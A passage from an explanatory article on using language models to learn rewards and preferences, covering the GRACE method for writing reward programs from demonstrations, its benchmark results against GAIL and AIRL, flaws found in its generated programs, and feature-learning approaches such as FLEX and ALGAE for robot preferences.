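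2. The algorithm scores each program on how well it separates expert states from the others.
3. It selects programs to revise, favouring those with high scores, and shows the model the code along with states that it scored badly. The model writes a new version.
4. The best programs survive, and the scoring and revision repeat for up to 100 generations.
5. In some tasks, an agent then trains on the best reward. Its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

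The score is the average of log D(s) over expert states plus the average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states, where

D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a|s))

and π(a|s) is the probability of the agent's action. If that probability is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.21. The adversarial method AIRL uses the same score to train a neural reward by following gradients. A program has no useful gradient, so GRACE has to try out revisions instead.

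On simulated robots, the results against deep IRL were mixed. The table gives the average true reward of agents trained on each learned reward. GAIL and AIRL were given 200 expert trajectories. GAIL is another adversarial method, which trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's.

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
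| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did clearly better than AIRL on Ant and worse than both networks on Humanoid. On Walker, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Sapora and colleagues suspected that the language model struggled to interpret Humanoid's long lists of numbers. Producing each reward took about 2,000 calls to the model.

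The advantage was much larger in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert trajectories per task, a single GRACE reward for many tasks led to 92 per cent success, against 31 per cent for GAIL with 2,000 trajectories and 95 per cent for the true reward. But GRACE's programs read a grid that labels every object and colour, while GAIL's network worked from images, so some of the difference comes from GRACE's more convenient input. Sapora and colleagues acknowledged that code is poorly suited to raw images and suggested letting programs call separate image-recognition models.

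Some programs also missed part of the task. In a level where the agent had to open two doors in order, GRACE often wrote programs that ignored the order. In another, the agent had to put two balls in the correct rooms, and the program sometimes rewarded picking them up and dropping them anywhere. An example of the agent doing the wrong thing could fix either program. Expert demonstrations don't contain such examples, so someone has to notice the fault or an agent has to find it by chance.

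### Reading the program

A readable program lets people look for such faults. For setting a timer on an Android phone, GRACE produced code that gives a small reward for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit from the left, and a maximum of 100 for entering the full time. The code gives the maximum even if the timer hasn't started. Someone who wants a running timer could see the problem and change the condition, which would be much harder with a neural network.

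However, the comments in a generated program can misdescribe its code. In the program that Sapora and colleagues print for Hopper, a comment describes one line as a bonus for negative values of the first state variable, because the expert's values are usually negative. The line actually adds twice the variable's value, which lowers the reward when the value is negative. Across all the lines that use this variable, a value of −1 contributes −2.5 and a value of 1 contributes −2, so the reward is slightly higher for the positive value, whose sign the comments associate with the learner.

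A more basic limitation is that readable code can still describe only how an expert's states look, much like the features a neural network learns from the same data. The Hopper program consists of bonuses and penalties on numbered state variables, chosen because their values differ between expert and learner. It contains no goal such as hopping forward.

### Common and personal preferences

A language model's knowledge of what is common affects which features it proposes more than it affects the estimate of how the person feels about them. For example, wanting a cup as close to a laptop as possible is unusual, but the distance between them is an ordinary feature. ALGAE could propose that feature and learn from the demonstrations that the person prefers closeness. Hwang and colleagues included such preferences in their simulations by giving features positive or negative weights.

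Unusual features are harder to produce. For example, a person might want the robot never to pass between them and the window, or to keep the cup's shadow off a drawing. FLEX's prompt asks for a feature that concerns one type of object, which excludes the first preference as well as one of the features that an expert taught with FERL, a penalty for passing above or between two objects. The second preference depends on the position of the light, which the scene description may not contain. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX handles widely held preferences well but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones.

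*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to suggest hidden preferences that could explain a change in someone's behaviour, and let the model question the person when it was unsure. Asking helps if the model recognises its uncertainty, but a model that is confident in one explanation is unlikely to ask about others.

The experiments with people don't show how often this would happen. In FLEX's user study, 12 participants typed their own corrections, but the researchers assigned the preferences and showed each participant the ideal path. Participants rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They did not rate it significantly easier to use. In a later test on a physical arm, experts gave the demonstrations used to set the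 weights. The people who operated Spot and the experts who guided the arm for Masked IRL also followed preferences the researchers had chosen.

Words can also express how much a feature matters, but FLEX doesn't use that information. If the robot already has a laptop feature and the user says "stay even further away", the feature list doesn't need to change. The feature's weight then depends on the demonstrations, even though the user has just indicated that it should be larger.
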